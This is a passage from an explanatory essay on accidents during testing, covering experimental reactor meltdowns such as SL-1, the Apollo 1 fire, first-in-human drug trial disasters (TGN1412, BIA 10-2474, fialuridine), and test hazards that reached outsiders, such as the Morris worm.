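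These counts mix prototypes with mature plants or leave prototypes out, so they allow only a rough comparison. Without the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1, the list of 11 shrinks to nine, or one accident per 1,600 reactor-years. Seven of the experimental and prototype reactors in this section (SL-1 and all those in the table except Windscale and Vinca) melted fuel between 1952 and 1969. To match a rate of one per 1,600, such reactors would have needed about 11,200 reactor-years of operation in those 18 years, or an average of more than 600 running at once, probably far more than the world had. If the average was nearer 200, which is only a guess, the rate was about one per 500 reactor-years.

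The comparison is rough, because only one fuel element melted in one of the seven reactors, and a list of commercial accidents may leave out damage that small. But even without that reactor, more than 500 experimental reactors would have had to be running at once for the two rates to match. Experimental reactors very probably melted their fuel more often than commercial ones, as we would expect from the record of new rockets.

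Accident rates calculated from a reactor's design are far lower than those in the historical record. Ramana cites an estimate by the French company Areva of one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design, a rate about 500 times lower than the one he counts for commercial reactors. The EPR is newer than the reactors that failed, so both figures could be right, but the gap resembles the one between NASA's estimate of the shuttle's risk and the shuttle's actual record.

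### What distance and low power prevented

Early reactors could fail this often without a public disaster partly because most of them were small. The stock of short-lived fission products in a reactor is roughly proportional to its power. SL-1 was designed for 3 megawatts of heat and Chernobyl's Unit 4 for about 3,200, so a comparable failure at SL-1 would release about a thousandth as much of this material. SL-1 had also been shut down for 11 days before the explosion. Radioactive iodine-131 decays by half every eight days, so more than 60 per cent of it was already gone.

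General Electric estimated that about 5 per cent of the fission products in SL-1 left the reactor vessel. Very little of the solid material left the building. That was fortunate, because the building was a quarter-inch steel shell with ordinary doors, and its designers had not meant it to contain an explosion. The army had accepted a building without containment because it planned to put such reactors in remote areas. The prototype stood on a government reserve, although a public highway passed within a mile.

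Distance and shielding also protected staff where managers insisted on them. *Criticality Accidents*, a review of 25 unplanned bursts at American government facilities, notes that nine happened behind heavy shielding and three at remote installations, which cut the chance of injury "almost to the vanishing point". All six deaths came in the other accidents. Of the 25 accidents, 14 happened in laboratory experiments and killed two people, six happened in production and killed one, and five happened in reactors and killed three, all at SL-1. SL-1's site in the Idaho desert kept the public at a distance, but the crew had to stand on the reactor's lid to do their work.

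Later prototypes gave up some of this protection. Fermi 1 was a much larger reactor near Detroit, and its power was low when the fuel melted only because the operators were still raising it slowly. It did have a strong containment building, which SL-1 lacked.

The people who cleaned up SL-1 also had to work close to the reactor. Five months after the explosion, radiation inside the building was as high as 200 roentgens an hour, and they could not wash the building down because water entering the vessel might have restarted the chain reaction. General Electric divided the work among about 475 people, many of whom used up three months' permitted dose in a few minutes. Fewer than 6 per cent of them exceeded the guideline, none by more than 16 per cent.

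## A dangerous test classed as safe, the Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed the Apollo 1 astronauts Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee on the launch pad in Florida. They were sitting on top of an unfueled rocket, rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, which NASA had planned for February. NASA and North American Aviation, which built the capsule, had classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous.

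In the "plugs-out" test, the crew would sit in the sealed capsule through a simulated countdown, and technicians would then disconnect the cables linking it to the ground, to match flight conditions as closely as possible. Afterwards the astronauts would practise an emergency escape. They had asked for this drill because a later test, which NASA did class as hazardous, would use a fully fuelled rocket.

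### How NASA decided which tests were dangerous

According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which uses the mission's original number, NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved any of the following:

- a fuelled vehicle
- hypergolic propellants, which ignite on contact with each other
- cryogenic systems, which hold extremely cold liquefied gases
- high-pressure tanks
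- live pyrotechnics, such as explosive bolts
- an altitude chamber, a sealed room from which pumps remove air to imitate conditions high above the ground

The list named dangerous equipment and substances. The capsule was dangerous because it combined more ordinary things: oxygen, nylon netting, Velcro and live wires. The list included none of these, and it had no entry for a fire inside the cabin.

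During altitude chamber tests in the previous months, technicians had filled this capsule with oxygen above atmospheric pressure four times, for six and a quarter hours in total. The criteria classed those tests as hazardous, but only because they took place in the chamber. The launch pad test was not classed as hazardous, although the crew would breathe the same oxygen at much the same pressure.

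The contractor's safety office drew up the list of hazardous tests from brief outlines, and safety staff at NASA's Kennedy Space Center checked it. They reviewed the detailed procedures only for tests on the list. The plugs-out test had already been classed as non-hazardous for an earlier, uncrewed spacecraft.

The first outline of the Apollo 1 version dates from July 1966. On 31 October, the planners decided to run the test with the astronauts inside, the hatch closed and the cabin full of pure oxygen. According to an appendix to NASA's report, this was a significant change, and there was enough time to write it into the procedure. But nobody reconsidered the rating, so the Kennedy safety office never received the procedure for review. On the Titan rocket programme, by contrast, safety staff reviewed every test procedure, whether or not the engineers thought it was dangerous.

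### Oxygen in flight and on the ground

NASA originally asked for a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment* reports that the agency switched to pure oxygen in August 1962, mainly to save weight. A mixture would also have needed equipment to measure and adjust the two gases, and if that equipment failed, the crew might lose consciousness before they noticed anything wrong. North American objected that one spark could start a raging fire. NASA replied that the cabin pressure in flight would be only 5 pounds per square inch (psi), about a third of normal air pressure, so a crew that acted quickly could control a fire. It added that the Mercury capsules were flying safely with pure oxygen.

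Those arguments were about flight. On the launch pad, technicians pressurized the cabin to 16.7 psi, slightly above the outside air pressure. Campbell's *The Apollo 1 Fire* (2017) explains that they did this to check for leaks.

At a given temperature, the amount of oxygen in a cabin is proportional to the pressure the oxygen exerts. Air is about 21 per cent oxygen, so at sea level, where air pressure is 14.7 psi, its oxygen exerts about 3.1 psi.

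| Atmosphere | Total pressure (psi) | Oxygen pressure (psi) | Oxygen compared with air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at sea level | 14.7 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Apollo cabin in flight | 5 | 5 | 1.6 times |
| Apollo 1 on the pad | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.4 times |

The cabin on the pad held more than three times as much oxygen as it would have in flight. Materials ignite more easily and burn faster in such an atmosphere, and far more of them can burn before the oxygen runs out. In ordinary air, nitrogen slows a fire by absorbing some of its heat, but the cabin had almost no nitrogen on the pad and would have had almost none in flight either.

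Two sets of tests suggest how much the pressure mattered. In pure oxygen at 5 psi, engineers could overload the capsule's Teflon-covered wires until they melted without starting a lasting fire. At 16.5 psi, sparks from an electric arc set fire to material several inches away. The comparison is rough because the heat sources differed. Campbell found no studies of burning in pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure that predated the accident, so NASA had much less evidence about the atmosphere on the pad than about the one in flight.

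### From a spark to three deaths

The astronauts entered the capsule at 1 p.m., and technicians closed the hatch at about 2.45. By 6.20 the countdown had stopped at ten minutes to launch because of communication problems, including a microphone the crew could not switch off. The fire began about ten minutes later. The times in the table come from recordings, instruments and, for the later events, witnesses and logs.

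| Time from the first report of fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | Brief disturbance in the capsule's electrical supply |
| 0 | An astronaut reports a fire in the cockpit |
| 6 seconds | Cabin pressure begins to rise |
| 7 seconds | Fire becomes intense |
| 15 seconds | Cabin bursts |
| 20 seconds | Pressure is back to that of the outside air; thick smoke and carbon monoxide form |
| 25 seconds | Cabin atmosphere is lethal |
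| About 1 minute | Technicians start to remove the hatches |
| About 5 minutes | All three hatches are open |
| 8 to 9 minutes | First firemen reach the capsule |

The NASA board thought that an electric arc probably started the fire near the floor, to the left of Grissom's couch. Power cables there passed under the sharp edge of a small metal door. Their Teflon insulation resisted fire well but was soft, so the edge could have worn through it. The fire destroyed both the cables and the edge of the door, so investigators could not prove that the arc occurred there. They reported that the exact fault would probably never be identified.

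An engineer at North American suggested that Grissom had scuffed a wire as he moved about. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that a congressional committee rejected this idea. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the board, testified that he and his colleagues had found no evidence for it.

The flames climbed nylon nets meant to stop objects falling into the equipment, spread across the ceiling and scattered burning drops of molten nylon. As the gas in the sealed cabin heated, its pressure rose. Engineers had designed the cabin to withstand about 13 psi more than the pressure outside, and it burst at 29 psi or more. If the amount of gas stayed roughly constant, its pressure was proportional to its absolute temperature, so a rise from 16.7 to 29 psi implies an average temperature of about 240 °C.

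The same pressure held the hatch shut. To get out, White had to turn a wrench to release six latches, then lift the inner hatch into the cabin. The hatch had an area of about 1,200 square inches. Before the fire, an excess pressure of 2 psi already pressed on it with a force of about 2,400 pounds. By the time the cabin burst, the force was

(29 − 14.7) × 1,200 ≈ 17,000 pounds.

The astronauts could release the pressure through a valve, but that took about 18 seconds in normal conditions, and a wall of flame probably kept Grissom from reaching it. The board estimated that opening the valve would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. Even with the pressure released, the crew would have needed at least 40 seconds to remove the three hatches. Campbell says the Apollo hatch had no explosive release because the hatch on Grissom's earlier Mercury capsule had blown off unexpectedly after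 splashdown.

White seems to have followed the escape procedure, because investigators found his harness still buckled, with the straps burned through. All three men died from breathing toxic gases, with burns contributing. Doctors estimated that they lost consciousness 15 to 30 seconds after the first spacesuit failed. One television technician remembered seeing them move for about two minutes, but the instrument readings and the other witnesses' accounts do not support such a long interval.

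### What the rating removed

The board, which could not find the fault that started the fire, instead identified six conditions that had led to the disaster:

- The cabin was sealed and contained pressurised oxygen.
- There was combustible material throughout the cabin.
- The power wiring was easily damaged.
- So was the plumbing, which carried a coolant that could burn and corrode.
- The crew had no adequate way to escape.
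- Arrangements for rescue and medical help were inadequate.

The board also concluded that the organisations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". Kennedy's safety office considered this the key finding, according to Apollo Explorer. Members of Congress criticised NASA because everyone on the board was a government employee. Six of the eight members worked for NASA, and one of them ran the Kennedy department that had approved the test procedure. These ties make the finding more credible, because it went against the interests of the people who signed it.

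Another appendix to NASA's report lists the precautions missing because of the rating. No fire engines or medical crews were at the pad, and the technicians were not required to have protective clothing. A team trained to get astronauts out of the capsule was waiting at the fire station for the escape drill, and the heavy-duty tool made for them was not in the room outside the hatch.

Technicians therefore had to attempt the rescue. They had removed the hatches many times, but never under emergency conditions. Working in relays, they relied mostly on touch because they could see only a few inches through the smoke. Nearly all the gas masks nearby were designed for poisonous vapours, not dense smoke. The technicians also knew that the solid-fuel escape rocket above the capsule might ignite.

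Better emergency arrangements would probably not have saved the crew. The trained team would have needed at least 70 seconds to remove the hatches, even after the pressure was released, but the atmosphere was lethal within about 25 seconds. According to the appendix, it is doubtful that any amount of emergency preparation would have prevented injury. Classing the test as hazardous could have saved the astronauts only if it had led someone to change the test beforehand, for example by filling the cabin with air or removing the nylon nets.

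A review might not have done this. The altitude chamber tests were rated hazardous, yet they went ahead with pure oxygen in the same capsule. NASA had no procedure for a serious fire inside a capsule on the ground, whatever the test's rating. A review by the safety office would have given more people a chance to notice the danger, but one of them would still have had to think of a cabin fire. Borman said that none of the astronauts "gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft".

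The rating was nevertheless a serious weakness, because so many precautions depended on it. If a test has four precautions, and each is independently missing one time in ten, all four are missing in one test out of 10,000. But if all four depend on a single rating that is wrong one time in a hundred, all four are missing in at least one test out of a hundred. Mistakes are also most likely when a hazard is unfamiliar, so the tests that planners understand least may be the most likely to lose their precautions.

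### Earlier fires and a run of successes

Fire in oxygen was not a new danger. Campbell counts four fires during US Air Force and Navy chamber tests with people inside in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Three of those tests used atmospheres planned for the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and the people in them escaped with smoke inhalation or burns. In one, in 1962, an Air Force colonel and a colleague narrowly escaped from a chamber in Texas while testing the Gemini spacesuit. Three more fires broke out during uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment in the two years before Apollo 1. At least one of those was in pure oxygen at 5 psi, the pressure NASA considered manageable. (The Soviet Union had also lost a cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, to a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but kept his death secret.)

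Researchers had published warnings too. A navy laboratory recommended that an atmosphere contain at most 40 per cent oxygen and at least 20 per cent nitrogen or another heavy inert gas. A 1963 paper on the choice of spacecraft atmosphere dismissed the advantage of adding an inert gas, arguing that "any habitable atmosphere will support combustion". That is true, but the argument leaves out how fast a fire spreads, which largely determines whether people can put it out or escape.

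On 28 April 1966, nine months before the accident, one of the Apollo equipment fires destroyed hardware during an uncrewed test of the system that controlled the cabin atmosphere. Discover reports that NASA dismissed the incident because it blamed most of the damage on a commercial heater that would not be used in flight. The heater may well have started the fire, but that did not explain why the fire spread or rule out other ways one could start.

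NASA responded to the fire by telling North American to look again at the flammable materials in the cabin and keep them away from electrical equipment. But the changes went only into Block II, the later version of the capsule that would fly to the Moon. Apollo 1 was a Block I capsule, and managers decided it was too close to launch to change. NASA had learned something useful from a failure that hurt nobody, but did not apply it to the next capsule that would carry a crew.

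NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) reprints a Senate committee's finding that there was no adequate explanation for why so many people had missed the danger. NASA officials told the committee they believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. If they had been right, the nylon could not have caught fire, despite the oxygen. But live wires ran through every major part of the cabin. North American had delivered the capsule to Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after that. Investigators later found many examples of poor wiring and a wrench socket left inside the capsule.

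The committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" that followed a long series of successful tests and launches in pure oxygen. Some of those tests used the same pressure as the Apollo 1 rehearsal, so they were relevant evidence that fires did not start often, but much weaker evidence that a fire would not start at all. American crews had made 16 spaceflights by January 1967 without a cabin fire. Even if the risk had been the same each time, the rule of succession would give a 1 in 18 chance of a fire on the next flight, and Apollo was a new and much more complex spacecraft.

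The successes were no evidence about the severity of a fire, which depended on the oxygen, the materials and the hatch. NASA could have learned how severe a fire would be, without risking anyone, by setting fire to a full-size model of the cabin. The board had engineers do this after the accident, and the test fire closely matched the real one in duration and pressure rise.

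## Drugs that passed animal tests and harmed the first people to take them

Drug companies routinely test new drugs on animals before people take them, whereas NASA burned a model of the Apollo 1 cabin only after a fire in the real one had killed the crew. The companies give the animals increasing doses and look for harm. In the first-in-human trial, the first study in which people take the drug, participants start on a small fraction of the dose that the animals tolerated. Three drugs that passed such animal tests still caused disasters: fialuridine in the United States in 1993, TGN1412 in London in 2006 and BIA 10-2474 in Rennes in 2016.

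### From an animal dose to a human dose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the usual calculation in 2005. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation by a member of a British industry task force, summarises it in five steps:

1. Find the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the test animals showed no harm.
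2. Convert it to a human equivalent dose, usually by body surface area.
3. Choose the most relevant species or, by default, the one that gives the lowest human dose.
4. Divide by a safety factor of at least ten.
5. Adjust the result in light of the dose at which the drug is expected to start working.

The conversion is necessary because large animals generally clear drugs more slowly relative to their weight than small ones, so a dose per kilogram that is safe for a monkey may be too much for a person. The FDA's standard factors divide a monkey's dose per kilogram by about three, and a rat's by about six, to get the equivalent human dose.

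Such conversions are less precise than they look. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical drug whose clearance (the rate at which the body removes it) is known in four species. A line through the four points fits them closely and predicts a clearance of 110 millilitres a minute in a person. But people are much heavier than the animals, and the 95 per cent prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970 millilitres a minute. If the true clearance were at the low end, a person's exposure would be about 18 times what the developers expected, more than a tenfold safety factor covers.

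The calculation also assumes that the drug does much the same thing in people as in the animals. In London, that assumption was wrong.

### TGN1412 in London

The company TeGenero hoped that its antibody TGN1412 would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune response. A T cell normally needs a signal through another receptor before CD28 can help activate it. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", meaning it could activate T cells with almost no other signal.

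Sims's figures show how far apart two ways of choosing the first dose can be.

| Basis for the dose | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent dose | 16 |
| After the tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 |
| MABEL, from the growth of human T cells in the laboratory | About 0.003 |
| MABEL, from the share of receptors occupied | About 0.001 |

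TeGenero used a safety factor well above the minimum. Its dose was 500 times lower than the NOAEL and 160 times lower than the human equivalent of the NOAEL. But it was still 30 to 100 times higher than the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people.

The receptor calculation needs only a few measurements. If *C* is the concentration of free antibody in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, then

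share of receptors occupied = *C* / (*C* + *K*).

At 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram man would receive 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of plasma. That gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, of which about 17.8 remain free after some of the drug attaches to cells. With *K* at 1.88, the first dose would have occupied 17.8 / 19.7, or about 90 per cent, of the receptors it could reach. Sims considers 90 per cent acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but suggests staying below 10 per cent for one that switches on a receptor like CD28.

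On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412 at a private unit that the contractor Parexel leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Two others received a placebo and stayed well, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The six had a cytokine storm, in which activated immune cells flood the body with signalling proteins that cause inflammation, and their organs began to fail. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that all six were in intensive care within 16 hours and that all survived. *Living in LALA land?* (Hale, 2024) says that some had permanent injuries.

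The staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. At that pace, six people will have received the drug before anyone sees a reaction that takes an hour to appear. Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010) reports that the first man was showing symptoms by the time the sixth received his dose. If the staff had treated one man and waited a day, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff later recommended such a wait for trials of this type (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*).

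### Why the monkeys stayed well

Investigators found no evidence that TGN1412 was contaminated or wrongly made. The drug had the effect its designers wanted, but far too strongly. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports the Duff group's conclusion that the drug had acted on its intended target.

TeGenero had chosen monkeys because their CD28 seemed to match the human version. Attarwala cites later work that found differences of up to 4 per cent in the part of the receptor where the antibody attaches. Emens and colleagues, writing six years after Attarwala, say that the sequence is the same in macaques and people and that TGN1412 binds equally well to both. They attribute the different reactions to effector memory T cells, which build up in the tissues after repeated infections and caused the storm. In people these cells keep their CD28, but in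 macaques they lose it as they mature. Giving the monkeys a higher dose could not have revealed the danger, so the 500-fold gap in dose offered much less protection than it seemed to.

Rodent tests were misleading for another reason. Laboratory mice and rats live in clean rooms and meet few infections, so they have few effector memory cells. They also have a relatively large supply of regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Low doses of a CD28 superagonist stimulate only the regulatory cells, while doses like the one used in London stimulate both kinds.

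Tests on human cells in a dish should have avoided the problem of differences between species, but the results depended on how the laboratory ran the test. Emens and colleagues report that ordinary human blood cells did not react to TGN1412. T cells become less responsive while they circulate in the blood, and researchers later restored their responsiveness by first growing the cells packed closely together, as they are in tissue. But Hale reproduces a figure from the company's own brochure for investigators, in which human T cells released large amounts of cytokines when TGN1412 was fixed to a surface. Both results can be correct, because fixing an antibody to a surface changes how it engages the cells.

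The team had other reasons for caution. The brochure mentioned the possibility of a cytokine reaction, and cytokine levels had risen moderately in the treated monkeys. An earlier antibody against T cells, OKT3, had caused similar cytokine storms two decades before, and doctors usually gave it with high doses of steroids in intensive care. The exact severity was hard to foresee, but the team could have anticipated this type of reaction and prepared for it without knowing anything about macaque memory cells.

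### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

Ten years later, the starting dose in the Rennes trial was low enough, but repeated larger doses harmed volunteers. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, mainly to treat nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Other companies had already tested about ten drugs of this kind in people, and had abandoned several because they did not work well enough, not because they were dangerous.

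ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) is the most detailed account of the accident. ANSM, the French medicines agency, had authorised the trial and later appointed the committee, which says it worked independently and did not judge the authorisation.

Bial had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, more species than is usual. From the highest doses that caused no observed harm in the animals (the NOAELs), the committee calculated that a dose of up to 96 milligrams was justified in people. Dividing the rats' three-month figure of 10 milligrams per kilogram by about six and multiplying by a body weight of 60 kilograms gives the same result. The planned maximum was 100 milligrams. The first dose, 0.25 milligrams, was 400 times lower, but the plan raised the dose until none of that margin was left, so the safety factor protected only the people who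 took the drug first.

The contractor Biotrial began with single doses in July 2015 and reached 100 milligrams in October without serious harm. Other volunteers then took the drug once a day for ten days. Each group had six people on the drug and two on a placebo.

| Doses taken | Total (milligrams) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 mg | 100 | No serious harm |
| Ten of 20 mg | 200 | No serious harm |
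| Five of 50 mg | 250 | One volunteer fell ill and later died |
| Six of 50 mg | 300 | Four of five volunteers fell ill |

The first volunteer went to hospital on the evening of 10 January 2016, after his fifth dose. Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose at eight the next morning, before his brain scan results were available. He was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. The others all went to hospital over the following days, although one had no symptoms. Two got worse for several days, then improved, but still had problems with memory and coordination when they left hospital. Scans of four of the six volunteers showed damage in the same unusual places, mainly the hippocampus and the pons, a part of the brainstem.

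If a drug's half-life in the body is *h* hours and people take it every 24 hours, a fraction *r* = 2^(−24/*h*) of each dose remains when they take the next. After *n* equal doses, the peak amount, compared with that after a single dose, is

(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*).

The half-life averaged about 10 hours in the volunteers who took a single 100-milligram dose, so *r* is about 0.19. At that value, the peak should rise by only 23 per cent and level off after about the third dose. In the 50-milligram group, however, the amount left in the blood before each dose was still rising at the fifth and sixth doses. The body had probably reached the limit of how fast it could remove the drug, so the half-life grew longer as the dose increased, and a formula based on single doses could not predict the build-up.

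Blood samples from the 20-milligram group already showed some sign of this, but the protocol did not require Biotrial to have those results before the next group began. Biotrial based the 50-milligram dose on measurements from the 10-milligram group, two steps earlier. It had doubled the daily dose at each step up to 20 milligrams, then multiplied it by 2.5. The committee thought it was common sense to use smaller increases at the higher doses, and that the jump to 50 milligrams had probably contributed significantly to the accident.

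The dose was also far higher than needed to block FAAH. Animal data had suggested that 10 to 40 milligrams would block it completely in people, but 5 milligrams was almost enough. At 50 milligrams, the extra drug could do little more to FAAH but could attach to other proteins. BIA 10-2474 was poorly suited to such doses because it began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a similar drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. The committee thought the drug most likely caused harm by binding to another protein, but it could not identify which one.

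A MABEL calculation based on the animal data would have had the same tenfold error. Only measurements in people could correct it, and the trial was producing them. The committee said Biotrial should have reviewed its planned doses as the results came in, which developers of other FAAH drugs had done.

Some earlier findings look like warnings in hindsight. A few rodents on very high doses had damage in the hippocampus, some monkeys had damage in the lower brainstem, and researchers had to put down several monkeys and two dogs. Two volunteers on 10 milligrams a day had brief spells of blurred vision. The committee decided none of this was a reason to forbid a trial, because very high doses make most animals ill in some way and a search after an accident will usually turn up something similar. But it also noted that animals had clearly tolerated other FAAH drugs better. That comparison justified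 more caution than the committee's general verdict suggests.

### Fialuridine's delayed harm

The drugs tested in London and Rennes made people ill within a week, but fialuridine took about three months. The US National Institutes of Health was testing it in patients with hepatitis B rather than healthy volunteers. Mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated about 100 times the human dose. Attarwala reports that 43 patients then took fialuridine for two or four weeks in a pilot study, and that a first look at the results showed no liver damage.

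In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers took every patient off the drug. This came too late to prevent severe liver damage in seven patients, five of whom died. The other two survived with liver transplants.

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA, and cells can build it into their own DNA. It accumulated in the DNA of liver cells, including the DNA in their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The cells could keep working for weeks while the damage built up, and stopping the drug did not remove the fialuridine already in their DNA. A pause between patients, which would have helped in London, could have helped here only if it had lasted more than three months.

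Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with a similar virus. After eight weeks the animals seemed well and had less virus in their blood. From about the twelfth week they lost weight and showed mitochondrial damage. An animal test could therefore have revealed the danger, but only if it used the right species and ran long enough. The 100-fold dose in the earlier studies did not make up for their short length.

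### How often first trials go wrong

These accidents were rare. *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016), a press release from the European Medicines Agency, counts about 14,700 phase I trials (the earliest stage of testing in people) in the European Union from 2005 to May 2016, with 305,000 participants. About 3,100 of these trials were first-in-human. The agency knew of only one severe incident besides Rennes, evidently the one in London. Two disasters in 3,100 trials is a rate of one in 1,550, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 430 to one in 13,000.

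The two drugs made 11 volunteers ill, or about one in 28,000 of all phase I participants. If first-in-human trials were of average size, they had about 64,000 participants, and the rate among them was closer to one in 6,000. A speaker at the *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* counted 12 reported deaths in phase I trials worldwide over 50 years. Five were possibly due to the drug being tested, a rate he put at one death per 500,000 participants.

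Less dramatic harm is more common. A serious adverse event is any death, threat to life, hospital stay or lasting disability during a trial, whatever its cause. In 394 Pfizer trials, such events occurred in about 0.3 per cent of 11,028 participations. Penn Today reports that half of them, including a case of dengue fever, had nothing to do with the drugs or the study procedures.

Newer figures are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials at a research unit in Leeds, England, from 2016 to 2021. The 3,194 participants had 15 serious adverse events, a rate of about 0.5 per cent. More than half reported an adverse event, but nine in ten events were mild, and the proportions of mild and severe events were about the same on placebo as on the drugs. First-in-human trials had fewer adverse events than the others, perhaps because their doses start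 so low. *Analysis of adverse events in early phase trials* found two serious events among 648 people in 16 European studies from 2023, neither caused by the drug.

These pooled results are good evidence about ordinary risks, but they cover only 475 trials, too few to measure the risk of a disaster. Even if every one had been a first-in-human trial with a one in 1,550 chance of disaster, there would be a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. The European count is large enough to include disasters, but it leaves out trials elsewhere, and the agency was describing harm to healthy volunteers. The count would not include fialuridine, and it probably would not include an experimental cancer treatment using modified T cells that Emens and colleagues describe. The first two patients who received that treatment died because the cells also attacked a protein in the heart.

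Even so, a disaster rate of about one in 1,550 is far below the 45 per cent failure rate of new rockets on their first flight. The comparison is partly unfair because a rocket failure seldom hurts anyone. Drug developers can also begin with a four-hundredth of the full dose, an option rocket engineers don't have.

### What animals and small groups can show

Six people are too few to reveal an uncommon side effect. If a drug seriously harms one person in a hundred, a group of six will miss it 94 per cent of the time. If a result counts as surprising only when its probability is below one in twenty, finding no harm in six people would be unsurprising even if the true risk were 39 per cent.

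In cases like those in London and Rennes, however, the size of the group matters less than how many people take the drug before its effects on the first of them are known. TGN1412 harmed all six men who received it, and 50 milligrams a day of BIA 10-2474 harmed five people out of six. One or two volunteers would probably have been enough to reveal either danger if the others had started later.

A change of dose, like a major upgrade to a rocket, makes earlier successes less informative. By January 2016, 84 people had taken BIA 10-2474 without serious harm, but none of them had taken 50 milligrams a day for five days. The rule of succession would put the next person's risk at one in 86, but that estimate doesn't account for the change of dose.

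When researchers raise doses slowly enough, a small group of volunteers can reveal a danger before it becomes a disaster. In February 2025 the company Septerna stopped a trial in healthy volunteers after two of them had severe rises in bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "phase I"* reports that both cases occurred at the highest repeated dose, the stage at which the Rennes trial also went wrong.

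Animal tests are best at finding harm that appears during the study and depends on biology that animals share with people. Giving the animals higher doses does little to reveal other kinds of harm, as the tests of TGN1412 in monkeys showed. Sims therefore recommends using both the animals' NOAEL and the human MABEL to choose a starting dose, and European guidelines from 2007 and 2017 address the same risks. But a low starting dose only postpones the risk, because doses must eventually reach the range where the drug acts on people if it is to work. At those doses, the volunteers' reactions are often the first reliable evidence of its effects.

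## When harm reaches people outside the test

A drug usually affects only the people who take it, so the trials in London and Rennes hurt only volunteers. Other tests have harmed outsiders. The risk to outsiders depends mainly on how far the released energy or material travels, whether the material can copy itself, whether the test takes place among the public, and whether the designers of the barriers relied on a wrong prediction.

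### How far the hazard travels

Radiation from a chain reaction weakens with the square of the distance, so the fatal accidents at Los Alamos injured nobody outside the room. Wind can carry dust and gas much farther, as it carried fallout from Castle Bravo to Rongelap and radioactive iodine from Windscale across the English countryside.

How remote a site must be depends on the material it handles. SL-1 exploded within a mile of a public highway and hurt no outsiders, but a mile would not have been enough at Sverdlovsk, where a Soviet military plant leaked anthrax in April 1979. The plant was producing anthrax, so this was not a test-phase accident. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. The official death toll was 66. Most of the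 patients lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, but animals caught the disease up to 60 kilometres away.

### Hazards that copy themselves

Distance gives little protection against something that can reproduce. If each infected person or computer infects *R* others on average, the outbreak dies out when *R* is below 1, just as a chain reaction does below critical. An outbreak that starts with one case averages two cases in total if *R* is 0.5, but more than 3,000 in the twentieth round of infection alone if *R* is 1.5. Some laboratory escapes have ended quickly. Koblentz (2024) told a US Senate committee that smallpox in 1978 and SARS in 2004 spread from infected researchers to only a few people outside the laboratory.

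On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program meant to measure the size of the internet. It broke into computers through flaws in common utility programs, copied itself and spread to others. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* explains that it also kept re-infecting computers that already had it, and the extra copies used up their processing power.

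*The Morris Worm*, an account written 30 years later, gives an estimate that the worm hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. Going from one computer to 6,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so the number must have doubled about every two hours on average, or faster. Spafford reports in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the disruption lasted many days. Cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents.

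Morris had no way to recall the program. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), he returned from dinner to find Cornell's computers sluggish and briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first. A Cornell commission concluded that he probably had not intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. Morris could probably have found the fault by testing the program on a few computers cut off from the network, because repeated infection would have slowed those too.

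### The influenza strain of 1977

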